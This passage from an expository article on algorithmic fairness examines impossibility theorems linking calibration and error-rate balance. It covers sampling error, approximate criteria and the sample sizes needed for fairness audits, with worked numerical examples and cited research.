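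In every row the last three numbers add up to the first. But in the sample of 50 per group, the score appears to overstate risk in group A by 4 points and understate it in group B by 2 points, although it is perfectly calibrated for both groups in the population. A sample with unequal base rates and imperfect predictions must violate at least one criterion, but that criterion may hold in the population.

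In the lucky sample, ten people in each group score 0.7, seven of them positives, and ten score 0.2, two of them positives. Both base rates are 45 percent, the score is calibrated, and the average score among positives is the same in both groups, as is the average among negatives. All three conditions hold exactly in the sample, though two of them fail in the population. This does not contradict the theorem, which makes an exception for equal base rates. Only about one random sample of this size in 11,000 would satisfy all three conditions exactly. An auditor can fail to reject them far more often, because a test does not reject a condition if the estimates come close enough to satisfying it.

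Perfect prediction can also occur in a sample by chance. A yes-or-no label that is correct for 90 percent of people will be correct for all ten people in a random sample 35 percent of the time. Very small samples may also make the comparison impossible. A random sample of ten people from a group with a base rate of 20 percent will contain no positives about 11 percent of the time, which leaves the average score for positives undefined.

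The theorem applies separately to populations and to samples. The identity relates the true base rates, error rates and violations in the population, and their estimates in the sample. Drawing conclusions about one set of values from the other requires statistical inference, which neither the identity nor the theorem covers.

### When the auditor has examined everyone

Sometimes an audit covers the whole population. Suppose the two thousand people in the example are everyone a county scored last year, and all their outcomes are on file. The false positive rates were 36 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, so the gap for last year was exactly 16 points.

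The county may still ask how much of the gap came from the score and how much from chance. To account for chance, Hedden (2021) puts the word "expected" into every criterion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. By chance, an algorithm can satisfy a criterion in expectation but violate it in the actual frequencies, or the reverse. When the probabilities and the frequencies differ, he holds that only the probabilities matter for the algorithm's fairness.

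Hedden's main example uses coin flips, which make the difference easy to calculate. Suppose ten people in each of two rooms hold coins that land heads with probability 0.6, and an algorithm gives everyone a score of 0.6. The scores equal the true probabilities. Yet both rooms will get exactly six heads only about 6 percent of the time, so an auditor who required the scores to match actual frequencies would find the algorithm miscalibrated the other 94 percent of the time. An algorithm that wrongly gave everyone 0.5 would match the frequency in any one room about 20 percent of the time.

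A person's probability of reoffending is unknown. Where no objective chance is involved, Hedden suggests using the probabilities that a reasonable person who knows how the algorithm works would assign. This fits his view of fairness but makes the criteria harder to check. He notes that part of the criteria's appeal is that anyone can check them by comparing predictions with outcomes, without looking inside the algorithm. If the criteria concern probabilities, even a complete list of outcomes is only evidence about whether they hold.

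The chance could also lie in the scoring rather than in the person. An applicant's ability to repay a loan may already be settled on the day of the application, while the score depends on random errors such as a typing error or a missing record.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They object that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins. A coin's bias is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's score normally comes from the records of similar people. They conclude that a criterion unnecessary for fair predictions about coins may still be necessary for fair predictions about people.

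Their objection concerns the ethics of prediction, but it also complicates the idea of an underlying chance. If the chance is a rate among similar people, it depends on who counts as similar. The rearrest rate might be 40 percent among 25-year-olds with two earlier arrests, and 25 percent among those who also have a job. The theorem's p_σ depends on the choice of features in the same way, and a more detailed feature vector will generally give the same person a different p_σ.

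The theorem applies to both frequencies and chances, because the law of total expectation, and therefore the gap identity, holds for both. For chances, each rate has to be a ratio of expected numbers, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' definition of calibration. The average of a percentage over many repetitions can differ slightly from this ratio, because the number of negatives also varies.

The appropriate reading depends on what the county is deciding. If it is deciding whom to compensate for wrongful detention last year, the actual counts matter and a standard error is irrelevant. If it is deciding whether to keep using the score, it is better to treat last year's defendants as one of many batches the process could have produced. The 16-point gap is then an estimate with a standard error of about 2.7 points, calculated as if the county had sampled people from a larger population.

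### Unpredictable people and scarce data

"Uncertainty" can mean the unpredictability of individuals or a lack of data. Among people whose true rate is 70 percent, nobody can tell from the available features which 30 percent will be negatives. A designer can reduce this unpredictability only by finding more informative features, not by collecting more cases of the same kind.

More data makes the estimate of the 70 percent more precise. Its standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten cases, 1.4 with a thousand, and 0.14 with a hundred thousand. But more data doesn't make it easier to predict the outcome for each new person with a score of 0.7.

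The criteria conflict because outcomes cannot be predicted perfectly, which keeps the errors on the left side of the gap identity above zero. An auditor with too little data may fail to detect the conflict. A larger audit will measure the violations more precisely but will not remove them.

In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove a result that includes uncertainty about individual outcomes but not uncertainty from sampling. They consider the best possible score, which equals the true outcome rate among people with the same features and group. To measure imbalance, they take the average score of people with the same outcome in each person's group, find its distance from the average score for that outcome across all groups, and average these distances over everyone. They show that this imbalance is at least as large as the average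 distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, multiplied by the share of the variance in outcomes that remains after taking features and group into account.

In the two-score example, with groups of equal size, the overall base rate is 45 percent and each group is 5 points away from it. If no further information would improve on the scores of 0.7 and 0.2, about 75 percent of the variance remains unexplained. Multiplying this share by the 5-point distance gives a bound of 0.037, which matches the actual imbalance in the example. The calculation does not use the number of cases. If the outcome were fully predictable, the unexplained share and the bound would both be zero, consistent with the theorem's exception for perfect prediction.

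### Scores learned from limited data

So far the score has been fixed, and the only sample has been the auditor's. Most scores also come from a sample, because a designer has to estimate outcome rates from training data. Too few cases in an audit can create or hide a disparity in the audit's results, whereas too few in training can make the score itself work worse for one group, and this disparity will affect everyone on whom a court or bank uses the score.

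Liu and colleagues examine what happens to calibration when a designer simply minimises prediction error and imposes no fairness constraint. They measure a score by its excess risk, which is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best possible score. They define the calibration gap as the average absolute difference between a score and the actual outcome rate among members of a group who receive it. If the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome, the calibration gap in a group that makes up a share q of the population is at most

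2 × √(excess risk / q).

If the excess risk is 0.0004, the gap is at most about 6 points in a group that makes up half the population, and at most about 13 points in one that makes up a tenth. The guarantee is weaker for the smaller group because its members contribute less to the average loss, which can stay small even when the errors about them are large.

The square root arises because the loss squares the error, so a score that is 10 percentage points off for everyone adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the average squared loss. A small excess loss can therefore accompany noticeable miscalibration. Liu and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in the worst case by constructing problems in which the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, while the calibration gap falls only in proportion to 1/√n. For a group that makes up a share q of the data, the rate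 is 1/√(qn). Four times as much data would then halve the gap, and a group that makes up a tenth of the data would need a training set ten times as large to match the rate for the whole sample.

These are worst cases, and the experiments were more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people and on records of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for many groupings, even when the model did not use the group attribute. Liu and colleagues expect this if the model is flexible enough, the training set is large enough and the other features roughly reveal group membership.

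As more training data brings the score closer to the best possible one, its calibration error approaches zero, but its imbalance approaches the positive amount described above. The calibration term in the gap identity therefore shrinks, and in the limit the two balance terms together equal the left side.

An auditor who reuses the training data may see this division even when it does not hold in the population. A standard logistic regression that includes an indicator for group makes each group's average score equal its base rate in the training data. The calibration term is therefore zero on that data, however small the sample, and the auditor needs new cases to test whether the average is right for other people.

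In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) makes a much stronger claim about limited data. He considers yes-or-no predictions where the features fully determine the outcome and a perfect rule exists. He divides the error rate outside a chosen group by the error rate inside it, with a floor on the denominator so that the ratio does not become very large when errors are tiny. For any learning method and any sample size, the worst-case expected value of this ratio is at least 1/4. Than concludes that no method can consistently avoid unequal performance across groups.

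The bound does not support this conclusion, because equal performance corresponds to a ratio of 1, which is well above 1/4. A rule that ignores the data and tosses a fair coin is wrong half the time in both groups in every possible world, so it achieves equality for any floor up to one half, although its predictions are useless. Since the denominator cannot exceed 1, an error rate of at least 1/4 outside the group in some possible world would be enough to give the bound. This resembles the older "no free lunch" theorem, according to which every learning method does badly on some problems.

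Than also argues that strict fairness may require exponentially many training cases. The argument lets the floor shrink slowly as the sample grows and derives a lower limit on the overall error from it. But the floor is only part of the yardstick, and the overall error does not depend on it. The limit holds for every floor up to 1 and is strongest when the floor is 1, where no number of cases is enough to guarantee a small error in every possible world. The result therefore concerns accuracy without assumptions and is little evidence of how many training cases fairness requires.

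Than's more modest point, that small groups are harder to learn about, is correct and does not depend on such a theorem. If a designer estimates a rate of 70 percent from a thousand members of one group and a hundred of another, the first estimate will typically be off by 1.4 percentage points and the second by 4.6.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give a more precise account of how estimation affects two groups that share a model. The frontier is the set of models that cannot be improved for one group, or made more equal between groups, without making something else worse. Earlier descriptions of this frontier, like the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, assumed a known population. Fallah and colleagues ask how close to the frontier a designer can get with a limited sample. They study linear predictions of a numerical outcome and define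 fairness as a small difference between the groups' average squared errors, so their results do not directly concern calibration or balance.

A simple case shows their main finding. Suppose the designer must predict the same number for everyone, and the ideal prediction is 0 for the red group and 1 for the blue group. If the designer cares equally about both groups, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives each a squared error of 0.25 (ignoring random noise). Now suppose that limited data lead to an estimate of 0.52. The red group's error rises to 0.2704 and the blue group's falls to 0.2304. Each group's error changes by about 0.02, roughly fifty times the 0.0004 rise in the average.

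Fallah and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Near the best compromise, overall error rises in proportion to the square of the estimation error, while each group's error changes in proportion to the estimation error itself. Under certain conditions and with large enough samples, either group has roughly a 50% or greater chance of being better off under the estimated model than under the ideal one. A designer who watches only the overall error can therefore miss a shift from one group to the other.

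Equal sample sizes do not necessarily solve this problem. Both groups share the model, so data about either group improve the predictions for both, and a mistake in the model causes larger prediction errors in the group whose features vary more widely. If a designer knows how the features vary in each group, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more data from the group that has more weight in the designer's objective, noisier outcomes or more widely varying features. If the designer also has to estimate that variation, this adds an error that grows with the difference between each group's best model. When that difference is large, they recommend samples of similar size, even if the designer cares more about one group.

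## How large a violation must there be when the criteria hold only approximately?

No real score meets any of the criteria exactly, so in practice it matters how far a score must miss them. A court might accept a difference of one point between two groups' average scores and reject a difference of ten. Whether a score can come close to meeting all the criteria at once depends on the base-rate gap and on how well the score predicts.

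### The approximate theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a second theorem for conditions that hold only to within a relative error ε. Approximate calibration lets the number of positives in each bin be between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the number the score implies. If 600 members of a group score 0.7, exact calibration requires 420 positives, while ε = 0.05 allows any number from 399 to 441. The approximate balance conditions let one group's average score be between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the other's.

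If a score meets all three approximate conditions, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

The proof follows the proof for exact criteria but keeps track of the errors. Approximate calibration makes each group's total score nearly equal to its number of positives, and approximate balance makes the class averages nearly equal across groups. The last step divides the accumulated errors, which are proportional to ε, by the base-rate gap, so a small gap would magnify them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore count base rates that differ by at most √ε as approximately equal. For larger gaps, dividing an error of order ε by at least √ε leaves an error of order √ε at most.

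As ε approaches zero, f(ε) does too, and the result becomes the exact theorem. But f(ε) shrinks slowly because it involves a square root. It is about 0.54 at ε = 0.10, 0.32 at 0.05 and 0.11 at 0.01.

| Relative tolerance ε | Largest base-rate gap that counts as nearly equal | Lowest average score for positives that counts as nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 points | 0.968 |
| 1% | 10.5 points | 0.895 |
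| 5% | 31.8 points | 0.682 |
| 10% | 53.7 points | 0.463 |

With a tolerance of 5 percent, the theorem therefore rules nothing out when base rates differ by less than 32 points. In the Broward County data, the base rates of Black and white defendants differed by 12 points. At a tolerance of 10 percent, a score that averages 0.463 for positives counts as nearly perfect, though hardly anyone would call it that.

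The theorem proves that a violation exists but puts only a weak lower bound on its size. In the example with scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the base rates are 50 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, and the positives' average scores are 0.62 and 0.55. For these figures the theorem rules out only tolerances below about 0.9 percent. The actual violation is far larger, because group A's negatives average 0.38, which is 27 percent higher than group B's 0.30.

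### A bound proportional to the base-rate gap

Matsui Smola and Smola obtain a much stronger bound by taking absolute values in the gap identity. The difference in calibration error plus a weighted average of the two imbalances must be at least the base-rate gap times the sum of one group's average errors for positives and for negatives. Violations are measured in points, and the bound grows in proportion to the base-rate gap.

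In the two-score example, this product is 0.076. If calibration is exact, at least one of the two imbalances must be at least 0.076. If the designer allows miscalibration, the difference in calibration error and the larger imbalance must add up to at least 0.076, so one of them must be at least 0.038.

These figures come from an equation in the proof. The published theorem is weaker because it uses the average error over the whole group instead of the sum of the two errors. Here the average is 0.38 and the sum is 0.76, so using the average halves both results.

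A designer can divide the violation among the criteria so that each is violated only slightly. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.025 from every score in group A and adds 0.025 to every score in group B. Each score is now 2.5 points away from the true outcome rate. The positives average 0.595 in group A and 0.575 in group B, and the negatives average 0.355 and 0.325. No criterion is off by more than 3 points, although the base rates still differ by 10 points and the scores are no more predictive than before. However, two people with identical records but in different groups now have scores 5 points apart.

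### Exact calibration with one error condition

Some designers will not give up calibration, even by 2.5 points. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that they can also satisfy only one condition on errors. Across groups, they can equalise the average scores of the negatives, those of the positives, or one weighted combination of the two kinds of error. Satisfying two different conditions of this sort again requires perfect prediction when base rates differ.

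Meeting even one equal-error condition while keeping calibration can require making one group's scores less accurate. Pleiss and colleagues assume that the designer already has the best calibrated score available for each group. The score for the group with the larger errors therefore cannot be improved, so the only way to equalise errors is to make the other group's score worse. Their method replaces the scores of a random share of the better-served group with that group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because randomly chosen members of a group have the outcome at the group's base rate.

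In the two-score example, group B's negatives average 0.30, and the designer needs to raise this to group A's 0.38 by replacing some of group B's scores with 0.40. This requires replacing 80 percent of them, since 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.38. Group B's positives then average only 0.43, compared with 0.62 in group A. This closes the 8-point gap among the negatives but widens the gap among the positives from 7 points to 19.

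Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates, and they find this troubling, since a court or hospital would be discarding information about people by lot. They tried the method on three data sets:

- In census data on income, they equalised the average understatement for high earners between men and women. This worked, but it widened the gap in the other kind of error and raised errors overall.
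- In heart-disease records of 906 adults, they compared middle-aged people with seniors and counted a missed condition three times as heavily as a false alarm. The weighted errors were almost equal to begin with, so the method changed little.
- In the COMPAS data they wanted equal average scores for Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. This proved impossible. Even a score that gave every white defendant the same base rate would not have produced errors large enough to match.

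They conclude that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better in practice than pursuing a relaxed version of both.

Pleiss and colleagues also prove an approximate impossibility theorem, which limits error rates to a constant multiple of the tolerances. The constant is 1,296 for the two balance conditions in our example, so the theorem rules nothing out unless the tolerances are below 0.08 of a percentage point. They say they meant only to prove that the conflict fades gradually, not to give a tight bound.

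### Labels that meet three criteria within a margin

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and that many models can satisfy supposedly incompatible criteria to within a small margin. They study yes-or-no labels and require similar false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups.

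They first listed, on a grid of whole percentages, the combinations of rates that obey Chouldechova's formula in both groups and differ between groups by no more than 0, 2, 5 or 10 points. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. With no margin, every combination had equal base rates, as the impossibility result requires. With a margin of 5 points, there were many combinations when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both base rates were near 50 percent.

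They also give a formula for the case where equal accuracy replaces equal predictive value. For a margin γ and a base-rate gap g, the feasible share of all pairs of error rates is 4γ/g − 4γ²/g², or 75 percent for a 5-point margin and a 20-point gap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because equal accuracy does not conflict with equal error rates the way equal predictive value does. For example, if both error rates are 20 percent in both groups, the label is 80 percent accurate in each group, whatever the base rates.

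The two-score example shows how a margin in percentage points can make the conflict seem to disappear. The original label had false positive rates of 36 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Suppose the court now keeps the high-risk label for only 250 of the 600 people in group A who score 0.7, and for 200 of the 400 in group B, choosing them at random. On average, 175 of those labelled in group A and 140 in group B will be positives. The predictive value is then 70 percent in both groups, the false negative rate is 65 percent in both, and the false positive rates are 15 and 10 percent. All three criteria hold within 5 percentage points. But a negative in group A is 1.5 times as likely to be labelled as a negative in group B, which is the ratio of the groups' odds of being positive in Chouldechova's formula. The court shrank the difference mainly by labelling fewer people, and it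 now misses almost two-thirds of the positives.

Bell and colleagues note that false positive rates of 0.2 and 4 percent would fall within a 5-point margin, although the second is twenty times the first. In their experiments on real data, they therefore required the ratio of each rate between groups to lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

The data came from Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese schools, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and a US census survey. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and grouping, an optimiser searched for a list of people to select that met all three ratios and contained at least 30 percent false positives. It found one for at least some list sizes in 29 of the 32 combinations, and for every list size in 15.

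Bell and colleagues observe that low base rates make it harder to satisfy the criteria even approximately. The ratio of the groups' odds, calculated here from their base rates, explains this pattern better than the percentage-point gap between those rates.

| Outcome and grouping | Lowest and highest base rate | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | List sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by race | 41.7%, 50.0% | 8.3 | 1.4 | All |
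| Travel time, by race | 48.5%, 69.2% | 20.6 | 2.4 | 5–55% |
| Income, by race | 25.3%, 44.9% | 19.6 | 2.4 | 5–50% |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3%, 10.7% | 6.4 | 2.7 | None |
| Taiwanese loans, by education | 10.5%, 25.4% | 14.9 | 2.9 | None |
| German exam, rural and urban | 8.6%, 27.0% | 18.4 | 3.9 | None |
| Diabetes, by sex | 44.8%, 90.1% | 45.3 | 11.2 | 5–10% |

All three failures have odds ratios above 2.6, and every success except the diabetes data has an odds ratio of 2.4 or below. Chouldechova's formula would lead us to expect this pattern.

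The diabetes case is an exception because one of the criteria, equal false negative rates, barely constrains the list. Of the 520 patients, 320 have diabetes. A list of 5 percent has 26 patients, about 18 of them with diabetes, so it misses about 94 percent of those who have it. No matter how the optimiser divides those 18 between men and women, the two false negative rates stay within about 14 percent of each other. Only the other two criteria matter, and meeting them exactly would make a man with diabetes about eleven times as likely to be on the list as a woman with diabetes. Few people would call that list fair to women if being on it led to treatment.

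A more general limitation is that the optimiser could see the true outcomes, so a successful search shows that an acceptable list exists, not that anyone could find it from people's features before the outcomes are known. Bell and colleagues correctly reply that some function could always pick out the people on the list, but such a function amounts to a record of the answers. They acknowledge that how to find such a model is still an open question.

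### Do these results contradict the theorem?

The two results do not contradict each other, because Kleinberg and colleagues describe what happens as the tolerance approaches zero, while Bell and colleagues use tolerances of 5 points or 20 percent. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 corresponds roughly to ε = 0.2 in the approximate theorem, and f(0.2) is about 0.94. At that tolerance the theorem permits almost any pair of base rates, including all 32 of Bell and colleagues' cases. The comparison is loose, since Kleinberg and colleagues require calibration at every score and Bell and colleagues check only the people who receive the label, but this difference makes a contradiction even less likely.

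They do leave different impressions of how easy approximate fairness is, and here it matters how the label comes about. *The Possibility of Fairness* allows any selection of people. Most courts and lenders apply one cut-off to one score, and a theorem in *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* shows how much less room that leaves. It covers the calibrated scores described earlier, whose higher values are increasingly common in one group relative to the other. Let p be the higher base rate and q the lower. At any cut-off where the ratios exist, at least one of these statements is true:

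- the false negative rate in the group with the lower base rate is at least p/q times that in the other group
- the false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate is at least (1 − q)/(1 − p) times that in the other group

For base rates of 50 and 40 percent, the two minimum ratios are 1.25 and 1.2. The ratios in the two-score example are 1.9 and 1.8. With Broward County's base rates of 51 and 39 percent, either the false negative rate is at least 1.3 times as high for white defendants or the false positive rate is at least 1.2 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS scores approximately meet the conditions, and both disparities exceed their minimums at the cut-off ProPublica used in its analysis.

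For the travel-time data, the minimum ratios between the groups with the highest and lowest base rates are about 1.4 and 1.7. If a score for that task met the theorem's conditions, no single cut-off for everybody could satisfy Bell and colleagues' criteria. Their optimiser found acceptable lists of up to 55 percent of the people, but a designer would have to produce such a list without using a single cut-off.

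Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) do this in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They sort an existing model's scores into bins and use an optimiser to choose, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one bin to another. The user sets tolerances for statistical parity, equalized odds and equal outcome rates at each score, and the optimiser minimises the total movement of scores within these tolerances. Further constraints keep most people near their original score and ensure that a higher bin still means a higher outcome rate. Equal outcome rates involve ratios of the unknown probabilities, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. Hsu and colleagues therefore reformulate it so that standard software can find a provably optimal solution.

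Hsu and colleagues report improvements on several criteria at once with little loss of predictive performance. But their tolerance applies to each bin separately, so differences can add up across bins. With ten bins and a tolerance of 2 points, the share of people in the top five bins could differ between the groups by 10 points. The method also moves people at random and treats the groups differently, so it is open to the same objection that Pleiss and colleagues raised against their own.

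Reich and Vijaykumar's approach avoids some of these compromises by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions. In the two-score example, the court could keep the calibrated scores and label about 89 percent of the people in group A who score 0.7. In group B, it would label everyone who scores 0.7 and a random 15 percent of those who score 0.2. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 32 percent and a false negative rate of about 26 percent. But the predictive values would differ, at 70 percent in group A and 61 percent in group B.

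### Choosing a tolerance

Whether any of these scores is acceptable depends on the tolerance, which none of the theorems specifies. Bell and colleagues recommend setting it in advance with the people affected and experts in the field. A 5-percentage-point difference in false positive rates means 500 extra mistakes per 10,000 negatives, and it matters a good deal whether each mistake is a night in jail or an unnecessary reminder letter. It also matters whether the tolerance is a difference or a ratio, as we saw with the rates of 15 and 10 percent.

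Some fairness toolkits recommend that ratios between groups stay within 80 to 125 percent, a range adapted from disparate-impact law. Critics cited in *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* call this borrowing "epistemic trespassing". The paper also warns against using its own minimum ratios to set expectations about disparities. That warning seems right, because a policy can be unacceptable even when a disparity is mathematically unavoidable under it.

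Sampling error, by contrast, depends on how many cases the auditor has. In the two-score example, the average scores of the negatives differ by 8 points. An auditor who draws 50 people from each group will typically have 25 and 30 negatives, which gives the difference a standard error of about 6 points. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 20 points. With 5,000 people from each group, it runs from about 7 to 9.

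From the larger sample, the auditor can learn that the score fails a tolerance of 5 points and meets a tolerance of 10, but not which tolerance to use. Some tests have a tolerance built in because an auditor with enough data can be certain that a difference exists and still judge it too small to matter.

Hsu and colleagues advise users to choose a tolerance larger than the sampling error, which is roughly 1/√n for a group of n people, or about 10 percentage points for a group of 100 and 1 point for a group of 10,000. This is sensible for an optimiser, because a tighter tolerance would fit the solution to noise in the sample. But it would be a perverse standard of fairness, since it would allow larger disparities for small groups than for large ones only because the data include fewer of their members.

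## How can a test on limited data pass every criterion at once?

In the two-score example, the false positive rates are 36 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and the false negative rates are 16 and 30 percent. Most courts would want to know about gaps of 16 and 14 percentage points. But in about 35 percent of audits, an auditor who examines 100 people from each group will reject neither equality of false positive rates nor equality of false negative rates. The positive predictive values really are equal, so the auditor will usually not reject that criterion either.

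### Standard errors of the gaps

Each rate uses only some of the people in the audit: the negatives, the positives or the people labelled high risk. If an auditor draws n people from a group with base rate p, about (1 − p)n of them will be negatives and pn will be positives. If a share q of the group has the label, about qn people will have it. The standard errors of the gaps between groups A and B are therefore:

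- false positive rate: √[FPR_A(1 − FPR_A)/((1 − p_A)n_A) + FPR_B(1 − FPR_B)/((1 − p_B)n_B)]
- false negative rate: √[FNR_A(1 − FNR_A)/(p_A n_A) + FNR_B(1 − FNR_B)/(p_B n_B)]
- positive predictive value: √[PPV_A(1 − PPV_A)/(q_A n_A) + PPV_B(1 − PPV_B)/(q_B n_B)]

The number of negatives in a random sample also varies, but Singh and colleagues show that this does not affect the standard error when samples are large.

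### The audit of 100 people per group

In the example, the auditor can expect 50 positives and 50 negatives from group A, and 40 positives and 60 negatives from group B. About 60 people in group A and 40 in group B will have the high-risk label. The standard errors are:

- false positive rate: √(0.36 × 0.64/50 + 0.20 × 0.80/60) = 0.085
- false negative rate: √(0.16 × 0.84/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/40) = 0.089
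- positive predictive value: √(0.70 × 0.30/60 + 0.70 × 0.30/40) = 0.094

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects equality if the estimated gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that means a gap above 0.167 for the false positive rate or 0.175 for the false negative rate. The true gaps are 0.16 and 0.14, so even an auditor whose sample matched the population exactly would not reject equality for either rate.

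The threshold for the false positive rate lies 0.08 standard errors above the true gap, and a normally distributed estimate falls below it 53 percent of the time. For the false negative rate, the threshold lies 0.39 standard errors above the true gap, and the estimate falls below it 65 percent of the time. The two estimates come from different people, negatives for the first and positives for the second, so we can multiply the probabilities. The chance that both estimates fall below their thresholds is 0.53 × 0.65, or about 0.35.

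| People per group | Standard error, false positive gap | Equality not rejected | Standard error, false negative gap | Equality not rejected | Neither rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.121 | 74% | 0.126 | 80% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.085 | 53% | 0.089 | 65% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.060 | 24% | 0.063 | 40% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.043 | 4% | 0.045 | 12% | 0.4% |

With about 250 people per group, the chance that the test rejects neither criterion falls below 5 percent. These figures are based on the normal approximation, and exact calculations may differ by a few percentage points in the smaller samples.

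The same figures apply to the balance conditions. Since everyone scores either 0.7 or 0.2, the average score of a group's negatives is 0.2 plus half the group's false positive rate. The gap in average scores is therefore half the gap in false positive rates, and its standard error is also half as large, so the test gives the same result. The same is true of the positives.

An audit of all the criteria must also test predictive values or calibration. Adding a test of equal positive predictive values lowers the chance of rejecting nothing only from 35 to 34 percent, after allowing for the correlation between the estimates. If the auditor instead adds a 5 percent test of calibration at every score, that test would wrongly reject calibration in at most 5 percent of audits. At least 30 percent of audits would therefore reject none of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions, although two of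 them are false.

### How many people does an audit need?

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the total sample size n that an auditor needs to detect a given gap:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [σ_A²/r + σ_B²/(1 − r)] / (τ − t)²

Here τ is the gap the auditor assumes exists, t is the tolerance, and r is group A's share of the sample. The first factor depends on the significance level and the power, and is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85 for a level of 5 percent and power of 80 percent. Each σ² is the variance for the group's rate before division by the sample size. For the false positive rate, it is FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p), which is 0.461 in group A and 0.267 in group B.

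With equal group sizes and no tolerance, the auditor needs 7.85 × 1.455/0.16² = 446 people, or 223 per group, to detect the gap in false positive rates with 80 percent power. Detecting the gap in false negative rates takes 636 people because that gap is smaller and group B has relatively few positives.

A tolerance increases these sample sizes, because the auditor must show that the true gap exceeds the tolerance, not just zero. If the court accepts a 5-point gap in false positive rates, the auditor needs 944 people to show that the true gap of 16 points is larger. If it accepts a 10-point gap, the auditor needs about 3,170.

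The total sample is smallest when the groups' shares are proportional to each group's σ. In the example, group A would make up 57 percent of the sample for testing false positive rates and 42 percent for testing false negative rates. One sample usually has to serve for both tests, and an equal split needs less than 3 percent more people than the best split for either test.

In other audits, the amount of data needed varies much more from one criterion to another. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared its performance for white and Black respondents and calculated the sample size needed to detect each observed gap with 80 percent power.

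| Measure | Gap between groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a high income | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) | 11 points | 1,379 |
| True negative rate (one minus the false positive rate) | 3 points | 6,540 |
| Positive predictive value | 6 points | 4,364 |
| Negative predictive value (share of low-income predictions that are correct) | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

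An auditor who collected 1,400 people to test the true positive rate would have at most about 25 percent power for the true negative rate and 35 percent for the positive predictive value. Failing to reject equality would therefore mean something different for each measure, even with the same people. Singh and colleagues leave open how to plan a single data set with adequate power for several kinds of audit.

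When an estimate is close to the cut-off, a trivial change can reverse the verdict. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and decision thresholds fixed and varied only how computers did the calculations, for example by storing numbers less precisely. For one language model and two simpler types of model, less precise configurations changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the cut-off, and none of the other 43.

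### Why calibration is harder to test

Calibration within groups must hold at every score in both groups, so an auditor has to divide the data into cells, one for each combination of score and group. The two-score example has only four cells, with 40 or 60 people in each. If the score had ten equally common values, each cell would hold about ten of the 100 people in its group, and an outcome rate near 50 percent would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

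The best-known calibration test of this kind is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test of 1980. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as measuring the differences between expected and observed numbers of events in subgroups. For a cell of m people with score v, the expected number of positives is E = mv. If O is the observed number, the cell adds (O − E)²/(mv(1 − v)) to the total. With four cells and a score not fitted to the same data, an auditor rejects calibration at the 5 percent level if the total exceeds 9.49.

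The redesigned score in the two-score example, which satisfied both balance conditions but was miscalibrated for group A, shows how little power this test can have. Suppose an auditor samples 100 people from each group, and the samples match the population exactly. In group A, 45 people score 0.7, and 35 of them are positives, compared with 31.5 expected if the score were calibrated. The other 55 score 0.2, and 15 of them are positives, compared with 11 expected. These two sets of people add 1.3 and 1.8 to the test statistic. Group B adds nothing because the score is calibrated there, so the total is only 3.1.

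In repeated samples of this size, the test rejects calibration about a quarter of the time. Tests of the two balance conditions, which hold for this score, would each wrongly reject in about 5 percent of audits. An audit of all three conditions would therefore reject nothing at least 65 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent for the original score. By the gap identity, the total violation is almost the same for the two scores (0.075 and 0.076), but the redesign moved it to calibration, the hardest criterion to test.

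An auditor can gain power by combining the cells. In group A, the redesigned score averages 0.425 and the base rate is 0.50. A test of this difference alone would reject calibration about 42 percent of the time. But it would miss errors that cancel out, as they did in the score described earlier, whose average matched the base rate even though both of its values were wrong.

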